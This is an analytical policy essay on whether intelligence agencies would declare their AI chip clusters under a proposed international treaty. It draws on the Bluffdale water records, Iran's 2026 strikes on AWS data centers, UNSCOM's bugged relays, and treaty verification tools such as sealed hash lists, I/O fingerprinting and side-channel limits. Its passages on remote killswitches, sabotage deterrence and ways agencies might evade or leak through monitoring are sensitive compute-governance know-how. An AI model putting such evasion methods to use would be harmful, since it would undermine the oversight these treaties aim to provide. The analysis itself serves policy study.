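Agencies may also want to hide how little they have, or how badly it works. The best example is the NSA's data center in Bluffdale, Utah, a storage and computing site. It opened long before the current AI boom, so it is evidence only by analogy.

The NSA disclosed that its Utah data center required 65 megawatts of power, Michigan Public (2013) reported. But it objected when a journalist asked the city for the center's water records. Techdirt's *Utah State Records Committee Orders City Of Bluffdale To Reveal Data* (2014) reports the agency's argument that anyone who knew the rate of water use could work out the center's computing power, and from that how much intelligence the NSA was collecting. The committee ordered the city to release the records.

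The records suggested that the center was in trouble. Army engineers had predicted that it would need a million gallons of water a day for cooling, but in its busiest month it used 6.2 million gallons, about a fifth of that rate, the Associated Press reported. Electrical problems had delayed the center's opening, and the NSA had refused to say whether it was running. James Bamford, who has written several books about the agency, guessed that it was not fully operational.

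Bamford could have been wrong, because low water use might also mean that the cooling worked better than expected, though he thought that unlikely. Either way, the NSA had published the size of the center but was unwilling to let people see how much it used the center. Regular power readings from an AI cluster would reveal the same kind of information, more precisely than a monthly water bill.

An AI register could embarrass an agency by revealing that its chips are old, badly connected, or idle because nobody has the right software or security clearance. The Pentagon has already called its own GPU clusters fragmented and inefficient, but only in general terms, whereas a register would show rivals which command has the problem. A rival that had overestimated the agency might then take more risks.

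An agency with few chips couldn't easily hide its weakness by exaggerating, because inspectors can go to a listed site and count the chips. If it declared 10,000 and had 2,000, it would soon be caught. Staying silent is a safer way to keep rivals overestimating it, so a weak agency may have as much reason to conceal as a strong one. A rival therefore can't assume that an agency that refuses to declare has something impressive to hide.

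### Does a chip count matter if the models stay secret?

Someone who favors declarations could reply that a rival who knew about the agency's chips would still know very little, because the register wouldn't contain the agency's models, data or list of targets.

In the British test, GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429, against $168 for its successor. An agency that switched to the successor could make about two and a half times as many break-ins for the same money, with no change to its register. Agencies can also lose access to models. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer Anthropic model after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). That could have reduced what those offices were able to do without removing any chips.

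The strength of this argument depends on whether rivals have models of similar quality. When they do, the side with more chips can run more copies, so the chip count is one of the more useful things to know. But comparing chip counts could mislead both sides if one side's models are far better. Nobody outside these agencies can say with confidence which situation applies, and the next model could change that.

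The argument also leaves out a rival's other sources. Intelligence analysts would combine the register with contracts, job advertisements, satellite images and intercepted messages. An analyst who already suspected that a base did code-breaking might learn a lot from the number of chips there, even though it would mean nothing to a newspaper reader.

The argument is probably right for a single national total reported once a year, because a rival would gain capacity figures that it may already be able to estimate from power supplies and chip sales. It is much weaker for the full MIRI register, which gives each cluster's address, is updated every 90 days, and includes monitoring that shows how hard the chips are working.

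Twenty-four chips in an ordinary office building add almost nothing to a country's computing capacity, but declaring them would reveal to a rival that an intelligence agency uses that building, and perhaps that a previously unknown program exists. Outsiders are also least likely to find very small clusters like this on their own. An agency could therefore be comfortable declaring its largest data center and still want to leave out a few servers.

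## Would declaring a cluster make it a target?

A government that reads a rival's register to learn secrets could also use it to plan an attack. Just before a war, an army could rank the listed clusters by size and plan to strike the largest first.

No register of declared AI clusters exists yet, so the closest evidence comes from two sets of attacks involving Iran. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that Iran had declared to international inspectors, and in 2026 Iran attacked commercial data centers in the Gulf that were not on any register.

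### What an attacker would get from the register

An attacker needs a cluster's coordinates to hit it with a missile or drone and, if missiles are scarce, some idea of which buildings are worth hitting. The register provides both. It doesn't show where a site's cooling units and generators are, but satellite photographs do, because this equipment is outdoors. Kahn (2026) explains in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new kind of war* that an attacker who destroys this equipment can take a data center offline without hitting the server halls.

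A saboteur works through someone inside the site or tampers with equipment before it arrives. The site's address is less useful for this than its chip types and interconnects, which suggest what spare parts it will order. The notices of planned moves would also show when chips would be in transit. But saboteurs usually need to know much more. Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked many Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. It worked because its makers knew in detail how the centrifuges' control systems were set up, and the MIRI register has nothing that specific.

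Hackers gain the least from a declaration. They don't need to know where a cluster is to break into its network, and many military clusters have no connection to the internet. Knowing the chip model narrows the search for software flaws, but most of the world's AI chips come from a few product lines, so a hacker could guess the model.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

Before sunrise on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. The United States and Israel had begun a military campaign against Iran, and Iran was retaliating against Gulf states that host American bases. Kahn reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any war. Amazon's site in Bahrain had a worse year:

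| Date in 2026 | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | UAE | Drones hit two data centers directly |
| March 1 | Bahrain | A strike nearby damaged a third |
| Late March | Bahrain | Drone activity disrupted the site again |
| April 1 | Bahrain | An Iranian strike caused a fire |
| July | Bahrain | Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the site |
| September 15 | Bahrain and UAE | Amazon said it could not recover some customers' data |

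*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from firefighting caused further damage. Amazon divides each region into zones that are supposed to fail independently, but in April a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline. In September the company gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had moved elsewhere by then. The July claim is less certain, because neither Amazon nor the Bahraini authorities had confirmed it at the time, according to *Iran Reports "Destruction" of AWS Data Center in Bahrain*.

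Iran's stated reason for the attack in Bahrain is directly relevant to declarations. The Fars news agency, which is close to the Revolutionary Guards, said the Guards had targeted the site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. After the April strike, the Guards again said they were aiming at data centers that supported such work, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain, causes temporary disruption* (2026). The US military runs some work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but Amazon declined to comment on the Iranian claim. It isn't publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any military computing.

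Fars's account of the first attack may be wrong. Jarnecki and Sylvia's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the UAE strikes as very likely deliberate but attributes the March 1 damage in Bahrain to debris from a strike nearby. Fars may therefore have given a motive for an accident. The repeated attacks on the same site are harder to explain as accidents.

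Iran didn't need a declaration to find any of these buildings. In March another Iranian news agency, Tasnim, published a list of technology sites across the region, most of them chosen for their role in AI or cloud computing, as Euronews (2026) reported. On April 3 a Revolutionary Guards officer released night-vision footage of the huge Stargate AI campus in Abu Dhabi, captioned "Nothing stays hidden to our sight", and threatened to destroy the campus, according to The Next Web (2026). An attacker would gain nothing from finding the address of a site that large on a register.

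Iran seems to have known much less about what the computers were doing. Jarnecki and Sylvia think it very unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the data centers it hit. Cloud companies don't publish customer lists or say where each customer's work runs, and they can move that work between regions. A register that identified military users would have given Iran this information. Iran could then have concentrated on the sites those users relied on, and a data center that served only banks might have been safer.

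Declaration might also have made no difference. Jarnecki and Sylvia suggest other motives, such as scaring investors away from the Gulf and disrupting daily life. An attacker with those aims can hit any well-known data center.

Who uses a site also affects whether attacking it is legal. Under the laws of war, a data center that an army owns or operates is a lawful target, and a purely civilian one is not. A shared one can be a lawful target if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. If a government declared that its army used a particular commercial data center, it would establish part of an attacker's legal case for striking it.

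The MIRI register doesn't record who owns or uses a cluster, but the treaty could reveal it anyway. An agency that requested the draft's lighter monitoring at one site out of fifty would show its rival which site it uses for sensitive work.

### The bombing of Iran's declared nuclear sites

The strikes on Iran's nuclear sites look like a much stronger warning against declaring a cluster. Iran had declared its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and its uranium facilities at Isfahan, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited them. Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States struck all three sites nine days later.

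But the attackers didn't need Iran's declarations to find Natanz and Fordow. An Iranian opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, before Iran had declared it. Iran told the IAEA about Fordow in September 2009, only days before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew about it. Leaving a site undeclared doesn't guarantee its safety either. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had never declared. And in June 2025 the attackers spared Bushehr, Iran's declared nuclear power station, where a direct hit could have spread radioactive material around the Gulf. They seem to have chosen targets by what each site could contribute to a bomb and what would happen if they hit it.

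Iran's complaint was mostly about the inspectors' findings. On June 12, the day before the first strikes, the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Iranian officials accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of giving Israel a pretext, and the agency of leaking confidential information. A few days into the war, Grossi said inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Iran's foreign ministry replied that his statement came too late. Israel had been preparing the operation for months, so the board's vote can't have caused it, though the vote may have made the attack easier to justify.

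Inspectors had publicly reported that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. That finding could also have made an attack more likely, because accurate information about a rival's progress can frighten a government into attacking. The equivalent for AI would be a quarterly update showing that an army had doubled its number of chips. But a rival that knew nothing might imagine something worse, so it is hard to say whether more information makes an attack more likely on balance.

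The attackers also lost information. In early July 2025 an Iranian law suspending cooperation with the IAEA took effect, and the remaining inspectors left within days. In September Iran agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but UN sanctions returned later that month. In November, after the IAEA's board demanded an account of the enriched uranium, Iran declared the arrangement over. By the end of the year the agency could no longer confirm where the uranium was. A government considering bombing registered clusters would have to expect to destroy some chips and lose track of the rest.

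### Designers who want clusters to be vulnerable

Defense ministries might hope that a treaty would make their clusters safer from attack. But some people designing such treaties want the clusters to stay easy to disable, because a state with well-defended clusters might finish training a forbidden model before anyone could stop it.

Scher and colleagues favor gathering chips into fewer places partly because consolidated chips are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. A state that expects others to succeed in stopping it has less reason to start. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow three ways of stopping a state.

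- The inspectorate could require equipment on the chips that lets the treaty's Executive Council switch them off remotely if it can't verify compliance. At the start the council would be the United States and China, and its decisions require consensus, so neither could legally use this switch on the other without consent. Hackers would have every reason to look for it, though.
- If a state seemed about to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, any other party could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. These are a last resort after measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency. The party taking action would have to explain itself publicly and stop once the threat was over, and other parties could not retaliate if it had followed the rules.
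- The drafters also suggest, as an optional extra, that American and Chinese officials could install killswitches in each other's clusters, so that either side could permanently shut down the other's if it withdrew.

The Executive Council would review each attack afterward and could recommend penalties if it found the attack unjustified. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block such a finding against itself, and an agency planning for the worst would take that into account.

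In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a theory of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals can escalate from spying on the project to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally bombing its data centers. Since every state knows this, the threat should deter them all from trying. They think a rough form of this deterrence already exists and want governments to stabilize it, partly by making the steps of escalation clear and by building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Scher and colleagues decided against requiring a minimum distance from cities, because many data centers are already near them and because they expect that attackers could shut one down without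 much collateral damage.

Both plans have the same drawback for the owner, which is that they reassure the rival by leaving the cluster exposed. A software company could accept that, since it doesn't expect to be at war, but an army may want to use its cluster during a war to track incoming missiles or choose targets. A bomb that stops a forbidden training run also stops everything else the chips are doing. The draft forbids parties to use Protective Actions as a pretext for broader military aims, but an agency would have to trust its rival to follow that rule when breaking it would be most useful.

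The draft does give one reason to declare a cluster, which is that a registered cluster that follows the rules is not a permitted target for a Protective Action. An undeclared cluster that someone discovers is much easier to present as part of a secret superintelligence project, so hiding a cluster in peacetime could make an attack on it more likely. Declaring would offer little protection in a war over something else, such as Taiwan, because military clusters would then be lawful targets whether or not they had followed the rules on training.

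### Hardening and dispersal

An agency could declare a cluster and then make it harder to destroy. The sites in the AI Arsenal request are supposed to be hardened, and Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, has suggested that data centers in the Middle East might need missile defenses. Military bases are more likely than Amazon's data centers to have such defenses already.

Burying a cluster is difficult because of heat. A data center that uses 100 megawatts has to get rid of nearly all of that as heat, so it would need large cooling equipment or outlets at the surface. An attacker could aim at those, which might stop the chips from running even if concrete protected them. The Pentagon said American bombers attacked Fordow, which lies deep under a mountain, by dropping their heaviest penetrating bombs down its ventilation shafts.

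Dispersal works better against missiles. Ten sites of 2,000 chips take more effort to destroy than one site of 20,000, and chips in shipping containers can move. The MIRI draft would restrict both defenses, because it requires states to consolidate their chips and to get approval before moving them. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic weapons, came with a classified agreement to exchange the coordinates of declared weapons, but it let mobile missiles operate within large declared areas. As a similar compromise, an AI treaty could let containers move within declared areas and have inspectors occasionally call in a few for counting.

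An agency can also protect its models by keeping copies in a dozen places at little cost, just as Amazon's customers kept their data if they had backups elsewhere. It can't copy its chips, though, and the MIRI draft would let the Executive Council limit how many new ones the world makes, so an army that lost a cluster might wait a long time for replacements.

### When a list protects: India and Pakistan

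India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear sites to help protect them from attack. On December 31, 1988, they signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Pakistan had feared a raid on its enrichment plant at Kahuta like the one that destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Every January 1, each government gives the other the latitude and longitude of its installations, including reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material.

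The agreement took effect in 1991, and the two governments have exchanged lists every year since 1992, through the Kargil war of 1999 and several other crises. The 35th exchange was on January 1, 2026, less than eight months after four days of fighting in which India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan. One of those bases is near the Kirana Hills, where some analysts think Pakistan stores nuclear weapons, and rumors spread that India had hit a storage site there. India's air force denied it, and the IAEA reported no radiation leak. There is no public evidence that either country has attacked a site on the lists.

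The lists may not be the reason for that record. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and bombing a reactor could contaminate the attacker's own territory. Neither deterrent would apply in the same way to an AI cluster. The lists are also confidential and nobody inspects them, and each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. So the agreement shows that hostile states can exchange coordinates for decades without using them for an attack, though they may leave some sites out.

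The idea could still be useful for AI. If a treaty promised that no party would attack a declared cluster that followed the rules, even in a war over something else, any cluster an agency didn't declare would go without that protection. The promise would be most credible for clusters that run hospitals or power grids as well as military work, because the parties would have reasons not to attack those even without the treaty. It would be least credible for a cluster helping to aim missiles at the other side.

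### Which clusters would be at greater risk?

Declaring a cluster adds the most danger when it is both hard to find and worth attacking. The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence above and apply to a register that gives exact locations.

| Type of cluster | What a rival probably knows already | Added risk of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Owned, above about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Location and rough size | Small |
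| Rented in a commercial data center | Location, but not the military use | Small, unless the entry reveals the user |
| Owned, 1,000 to 10,000, on a known base | The base, but perhaps not the building | Moderate |
| In containers or command posts in the field | Very little | Large |
| A few dozen chips in an unmarked office | Nothing | Small for the chips, possibly large for the people |

The largest sites are visible from space, so their owners gain little safety by keeping them off a register. Declaring a mid-sized cluster is riskier. If a military base had two hundred buildings and one held 3,000 chips, a rival would have photographs of the base but might not know which building to target. With a register, it could identify the building without sending a spy and wouldn't have to bomb several to hit the right one.

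Field clusters depend on not being found, and an enemy may badly want to stop the work they do. Because they move, a quarterly list of their addresses would soon be out of date, but two weeks' notice of every move would keep it current. The chips in the unmarked office would hardly justify a missile strike, but declaring them could lead an enemy to the intelligence officers who work there.

In most of these cases, the danger comes from declaring the exact address or the name of the user, not the number of chips. A ministry that feared attack could reasonably withhold the coordinates of its field clusters, but that fear would be a poor reason to leave their chips out of a national total.

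## Why do agencies distrust inspectors, and what can reduce the risk?

Even if a treaty let an army withhold the coordinates of its clusters, someone would still have to check the rest of the declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, of which seven call for on-site inspectors and six for challenge inspections. An intelligence agency is likely to see a foreign inspector as a spy. No inspectorate has checked a military AI cluster, so the evidence for that fear comes from weapons inspections, especially those in Iraq in the 1990s.

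### The UN inspectors in Iraq

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up a commission, UNSCOM, to check that it did. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own. It borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane.

Until 1995, Iraq falsely denied ever having had an offensive biological weapons program, and it moved documents and equipment to keep them from UN inspectors. UNSCOM began investigating the organizations hiding them, and from 1996 it listened to their radio traffic with help from several governments. Two of these organizations, the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, also guarded Saddam Hussein, so an inspector who learned how they moved files around Baghdad was also learning how they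 moved him.

Iraq accused inspectors from UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission, of spying for the United States and expelled the Americans among them in November 1997. The accusation was partly true. In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's eavesdropping for its own purposes. On March 2, Barton Gellman of the Post, citing US government employees and documents, reported that American intelligence had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's radio relays without the commission's knowledge. The relays carried pictures to Baghdad from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi industrial sites, and the antennas were there to intercept Iraqi military communications.

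The inspectors left Iraq on December 16, 1998, just before the United States and Britain began Desert Fox, a four-day bombing campaign officially meant to weaken Iraq's ability to make banned weapons. William Arkin, a military analyst who studied the target list, wrote in the Post in January 1999 that only 13 of the 100 targets had to do with chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Another 49 belonged to the regime itself, including palaces, secret police and guard units. Arkin thought that intelligence from UNSCOM had helped Washington choose them. Scher and colleagues cite Desert Fox as a precedent for the Protective Actions in the MIRI draft, but that precedent is unlikely to reassure an agency that knows what was on the target list.

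After his capture, Saddam Hussein told the FBI that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. According to the bureau's notes of the conversation, which took place on June 11, 2004, and which the National Security Archive published in 2009, he thought the inspectors would have shown Iran where to do the most damage. He pointed to his arm and said that a blow to the forearm does less harm than one to the elbow or wrist. Ali Hassan al-Majid, a senior official known as Chemical Ali, told American interviewers that Saddam had assured colleagues Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt, because that might encourage Israel to attack. Woods, Lacey and Murray reported this account in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006.

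Both men were prisoners with reasons to make their decisions look sensible. But the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had secretly destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, so Iraq did have a weakness to hide, although hiding it only made Washington more suspicious.

Iraq is an extreme case because it was a defeated country that had to accept inspection, whereas the United States or China could refuse an inspector or leave the treaty. The story of the cameras applies best to AI, since UNSCOM's equipment could become a listening device without its staff being dishonest. American agencies used the equipment this way themselves, so they have particular reason to believe that a rival would try the same.

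### How secrets could leave a data center

The MIRI draft lists several ways to check what chips are doing, and other proposals add interviews with staff. Each of these methods could reveal more than the inspectors need.

| Method | What inspectors need from it | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Walking through the site | Number and type of chips, cabling | Layout, guard routines, labels, faces |
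| Cameras | Proof that nobody has moved the chips | Visitors, night shifts, screens in view |
| Power and heat sensors | How hard the chips are working | A surge before an operation |
| Network taps | Whether traffic matches the declared work | The traffic itself, unless the device conceals it |
| Re-running a sample of the work | Whether the declaration was true | Code, data and the model |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Names of people in secret jobs |

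Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that interviews and whistleblower programs could be ready soonest, because they need little new technology. But an intelligence agency may object more to a rival meeting its staff than to one counting its chips.

Equipment may worry the agency even more than people do. Guards can follow an inspector and search him on the way out, but a sensor stays for years. The agency will want to open it to make sure it isn't a bug, while the inspectors will want it sealed, because an agency that can open a sensor can also make it report false data. Nuclear arms control partly solves this by making several copies of each device and choosing at random which ones to install and which to take apart. This works less well for complicated electronics. Naci Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust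 AI compute verification* (2026), notes that researchers have built sabotaged chips without adding any circuits, by changing how the factory treats the silicon. Even an electron microscope would probably miss the change.

After the data leaves the site, its safety depends on whoever receives it. In 2025 Iran accused the nuclear inspectorate of leaking. Outsiders can also steal from an honest inspectorate. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian officers with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in a car next to the headquarters of the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague.

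### The MIRI draft's rules on access

Article VII of the MIRI draft allows lighter monitoring at sensitive sites. Such a site might have more automated monitoring, fewer visits by foreigners and stricter security during those visits. Scher and colleagues worry that other countries might find this arrangement unfair.

The same article also limits how light this monitoring can be. If the inspectorate can't get enough assurance that a cluster isn't doing forbidden work, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. An agency could therefore bargain over the monitoring method, but it would lose the use of its chips if the method gave inspectors too little assurance.

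The bigger problem is that Article X requires unfiltered sharing of the register, monitoring data and inspection results with the United States and China. For an American agency, this means that China's intelligence services get the readings from its most sensitive sites. Article VII protects those sites by replacing people with instruments, but instruments produce detailed records, which must then be shared with the rival under Article X. A power meter would show an analyst in Beijing the site's power use for every hour of the year, while an inspector who visits twice a year might notice very little.

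Article X also conflicts with itself. It requires the inspectorate to protect states' secrets, and it requires the team on a challenge inspection to report only what is pertinent to the agreement. But if the team's photographs and notes count as information that the inspectorate generated, they would go to both capitals, even if they show details the team left out of its report.

The drafters included the clause because they expect that neither the US nor the Chinese government would trust an international body's verdict without seeing the evidence. Those two governments would at least be exposing their clusters to each other, but French, Indian or Russian agencies would expose theirs to both without an equal right to the raw data.

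A different article of the draft offers a possible fix. For secrets that come out of monitoring AI researchers, it proposes borrowing the "third party rule" of intelligence alliances, under which a government that receives a secret can't pass it on without the originator's permission. If this rule covered sensitive clusters, the inspectorate could keep the raw readings and report only its conclusion. But the United States and China would then have to trust that conclusion, and the drafters think the two countries won't.

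### Challenge inspections and managed access

A challenge inspection is especially hard on a secret site because the owner doesn't choose the day. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand one anywhere in another member's territory, including on a military base. Scher and colleagues modeled their rule on this provision, with large changes.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
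|---|---|---|
| How to stop a request | Three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it | The United States or China objects |
| Time until access | Up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country | 24 hours after the council calls for it |
| Choice of inspectors | The inspectorate picks from a list that states can object to in advance | The inspected and requesting parties both approve the team |
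| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each party's territory |

The MIRI version is faster but weaker against the two countries that matter most. Because the council decides by consensus, either could block an inspection of its own agencies. This veto would protect their secrets very well but do little to reassure the other side. Other countries would have no veto, though they could reject individual inspectors.

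The limit of 20 is close to the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia allowed each other under New START, the 2010 treaty on nuclear weapons, so it isn't an outlandish burden. The 24-hour period is more troublesome, because officials from another party could watch the site and inspect any people or vehicles that left. This would be a nuisance at a commercial data center, but at an intelligence headquarters it would let a foreign government see and identify much of the staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts departing people and their private cars from such searches. An AI treaty could do the same, but someone could then leave with a drive in their pocket.

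Once inspectors are inside, the convention lets the host protect secrets through managed access. The host can remove papers, cover equipment and limit chemical analysis to testing whether a banned substance is present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. Britain rehearsed such inspections at its own government and military sites around 1990 and found that it could largely protect its secrets.

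Nobody knows how well this would work in a hostile inspection, because no member has ever requested one. Governments may fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. US law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. New START provides better evidence. Under that treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' shape. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the inspections stopped in 2020.

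Managed access would suit inspectors who only want to count chips. Suppose a hall has 42 racks, and four of them hold more powerful chips than the agency declared. Inspectors who open ten racks at random have about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one of the four, while the other 32 racks stay shut. Repeated visits would raise that chance.

It is much less useful for finding out what the chips are doing. The convention allows precautions such as covering computers and logging them off, but in a data center, unlike in a chemical plant, the computers are what the inspectors came to see.

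### Separate compounds and checks from outside

An agency could also keep its AI chips away from its other secrets. Under the MIRI draft, states should already avoid mixing AI chips with other computers, mainly because mixed sites are harder to check. START I similarly kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. An agency would want to go further and put the cluster in a separate compound with its own gate and power supply, connected to headquarters by cable. Inspectors could then visit the chips without passing the analysts' offices.

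Separating AI chips from an agency's other work is easiest at sites that haven't been built yet. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes guidelines for designing nuclear plants that are easy to inspect, and the Pentagon could plan the AI Arsenal data centers the same way if Congress funds them. Separation would be expensive for the scattered clusters the Pentagon already has, and impossible for computers on a ship or in a command vehicle. A compound containing only AI chips is also easier to recognize and attack. And separation protects only the agency's other work, since inspectors might still learn what the cluster itself was for.

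Agencies could also keep inspectors outside altogether. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent thirteen years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Magna, Utah. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they had no right to move freely inside. This worked because a missile is big and has to leave through the gate. Gate checks would be good at catching unannounced deliveries of chips, but they would not catch a trained model being sent out over a cable.

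Inspectors could also measure the cluster's power use from outside the fence. But according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Software that also analyzes network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95 percent accuracy, but only when the owner wasn't trying to disguise the work. Power monitoring might therefore reveal which weeks an agency's cluster is busy without proving that it isn't doing prohibited work.

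Restricting the cables might reveal less than taking a measurement. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of chips, with fast links inside each group but links between groups that are too slow for a shared training run. Inspectors would need to see the cabling but none of the code. The groups in their example have 128 chips, which is too many for the MIRI draft, because 128 H100s alone could reach its limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three months. The groups would have to be much smaller, which would make it harder to run the largest models. Better methods of training over slow links would also weaken the restriction.

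### Confidential annexes and sealed lists

Treaties often put their most sensitive details in confidential annexes, as START I did with the coordinates of missiles. This hides the details from journalists, terrorists and third countries, but not from the rival state, which is usually the one the agency fears.

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) propose a way around this for nuclear weapons in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. Their method uses hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can work backward from the hash to the file, but any change to the file produces a different hash. To apply the method to AI, an agency would write an entry for each cluster, add a random number so that a rival couldn't guess the contents, and hand over only the hashes. When the inspectorate picked an entry to check,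 the agency would reveal it and keep the others sealed. Inspectors would then recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the entry since the declaration.

A sealed list, like an open one, doesn't prove that the agency has listed everything, but it makes omissions risky. If a satellite found a suspicious building, the agency would have to produce a matching entry from the list it had already handed over. If it couldn't, any cluster there would be undeclared. The rival would learn only the number of entries and the details of those it checked, though over the years enough checks could add up to a full list of targets.

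### Equipment that reports only a yes or no

Nuclear researchers have long tried to build devices that measure a warhead and show inspectors only a yes or no, because the full measurement would reveal its design. Two American systems, CIVET and TRIS, work this way. Governments have used only much simpler instruments in treaty inspections, such as neutron detectors that helped tell a permitted Soviet missile from a banned one. Cankaya writes in a draft that after three decades of work on electronics that rival states could both trust, researchers have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

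Work on similar equipment for AI has moved quickly on paper. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that would sit on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. It would work in four steps:

1. The device calculates hashes of all the traffic and sends only these to the inspectors.
2. A passive glass splitter gives the owner a copy of the outgoing signal, so the owner can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving.
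3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the original data to a sealed set of computers.
4. Those computers check that the data matches the hashes and that the declared work really would have produced it, and then release only an answer that both sides agreed on beforehand.

Cankaya's draft describes sealed computers that would stay inside the owner's building. The owner, the inspectors and a third party would each supply a separate machine, and an answer would be released only if their results matched, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

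If one record in every thousand is false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however big the cluster is.

The device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They designed it for companies that serve chatbots to customers, and they assume that at least about as much data leaves the cluster as enters it. A cluster that processes intercepted messages would probably take in far more data than it sends out, so the design might need changes for an intelligence agency.

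Such an agency would also have to put real intercepts into a room with a machine its rival had built. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines how to stop data from escaping a monitored cluster by routes other than the cables. It tentatively concludes that guards, inspections and cheap shielding could hold leaks to a few thousand bits per second, for less than 1 percent of the cluster's cost. That conclusion rests on a three-week survey, and nobody has built a prototype.

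A leak of 5,000 bits per second is tolerable if the worry is that the owner is cheating, because smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. It is far too much if the worry is that inspectors are stealing secrets, since a list of a thousand names would take about half a minute. Cankaya's draft accepts that there is practically no tolerance for leaks toward the inspectors. The sealed computers might fill only three racks, which would make them easier to guard than a whole data center, but the inspectors' machine could still leak information one bit at a time through deliberate failures. The two sides would have to agree on how many failures to allow before someone investigated.

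Innocent errors also cause problems, because a mismatch could mean either that the agency cheated or that the software had a bug. If false alarms were common, real cheating could be mistaken for one. But if every alarm led to a full inspection, the agency would lose the privacy that the equipment was supposed to provide.

The technology that could reduce the need for physical inspection would not be ready for a treaty signed next year. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. Counters built into the chips, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and about another four years to become widespread. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around most of the technical methods until there has been much more research and testing. Scher and Thiergart would substitute more physical access for immature technology,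 so an early treaty would probably depend on human inspectors and simple sensors. Agencies would then face the most intrusive inspections at the start, before they had much experience with them.

### Can an inspectorate keep a secret?

Some international bodies have persuaded governments to trust them with secret information. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied intelligence that states gave to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A government that knows about another country's secret nuclear plant may want to report it but fear exposing how it found out. Carnegie and Carson found that when the agency got better at protecting such intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

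That is encouraging, but those secrets were about other countries. Sharing a photograph of another country's plant puts a source at risk, whereas opening one's own cluster to inspectors could put a whole operation at risk. Carnegie and Carson's book, *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), also covers companies that give their own confidential data to international bodies in trade and investment disputes. This is a slightly closer comparison, but a company's pricing data is still very different from a spy agency's list of targets.

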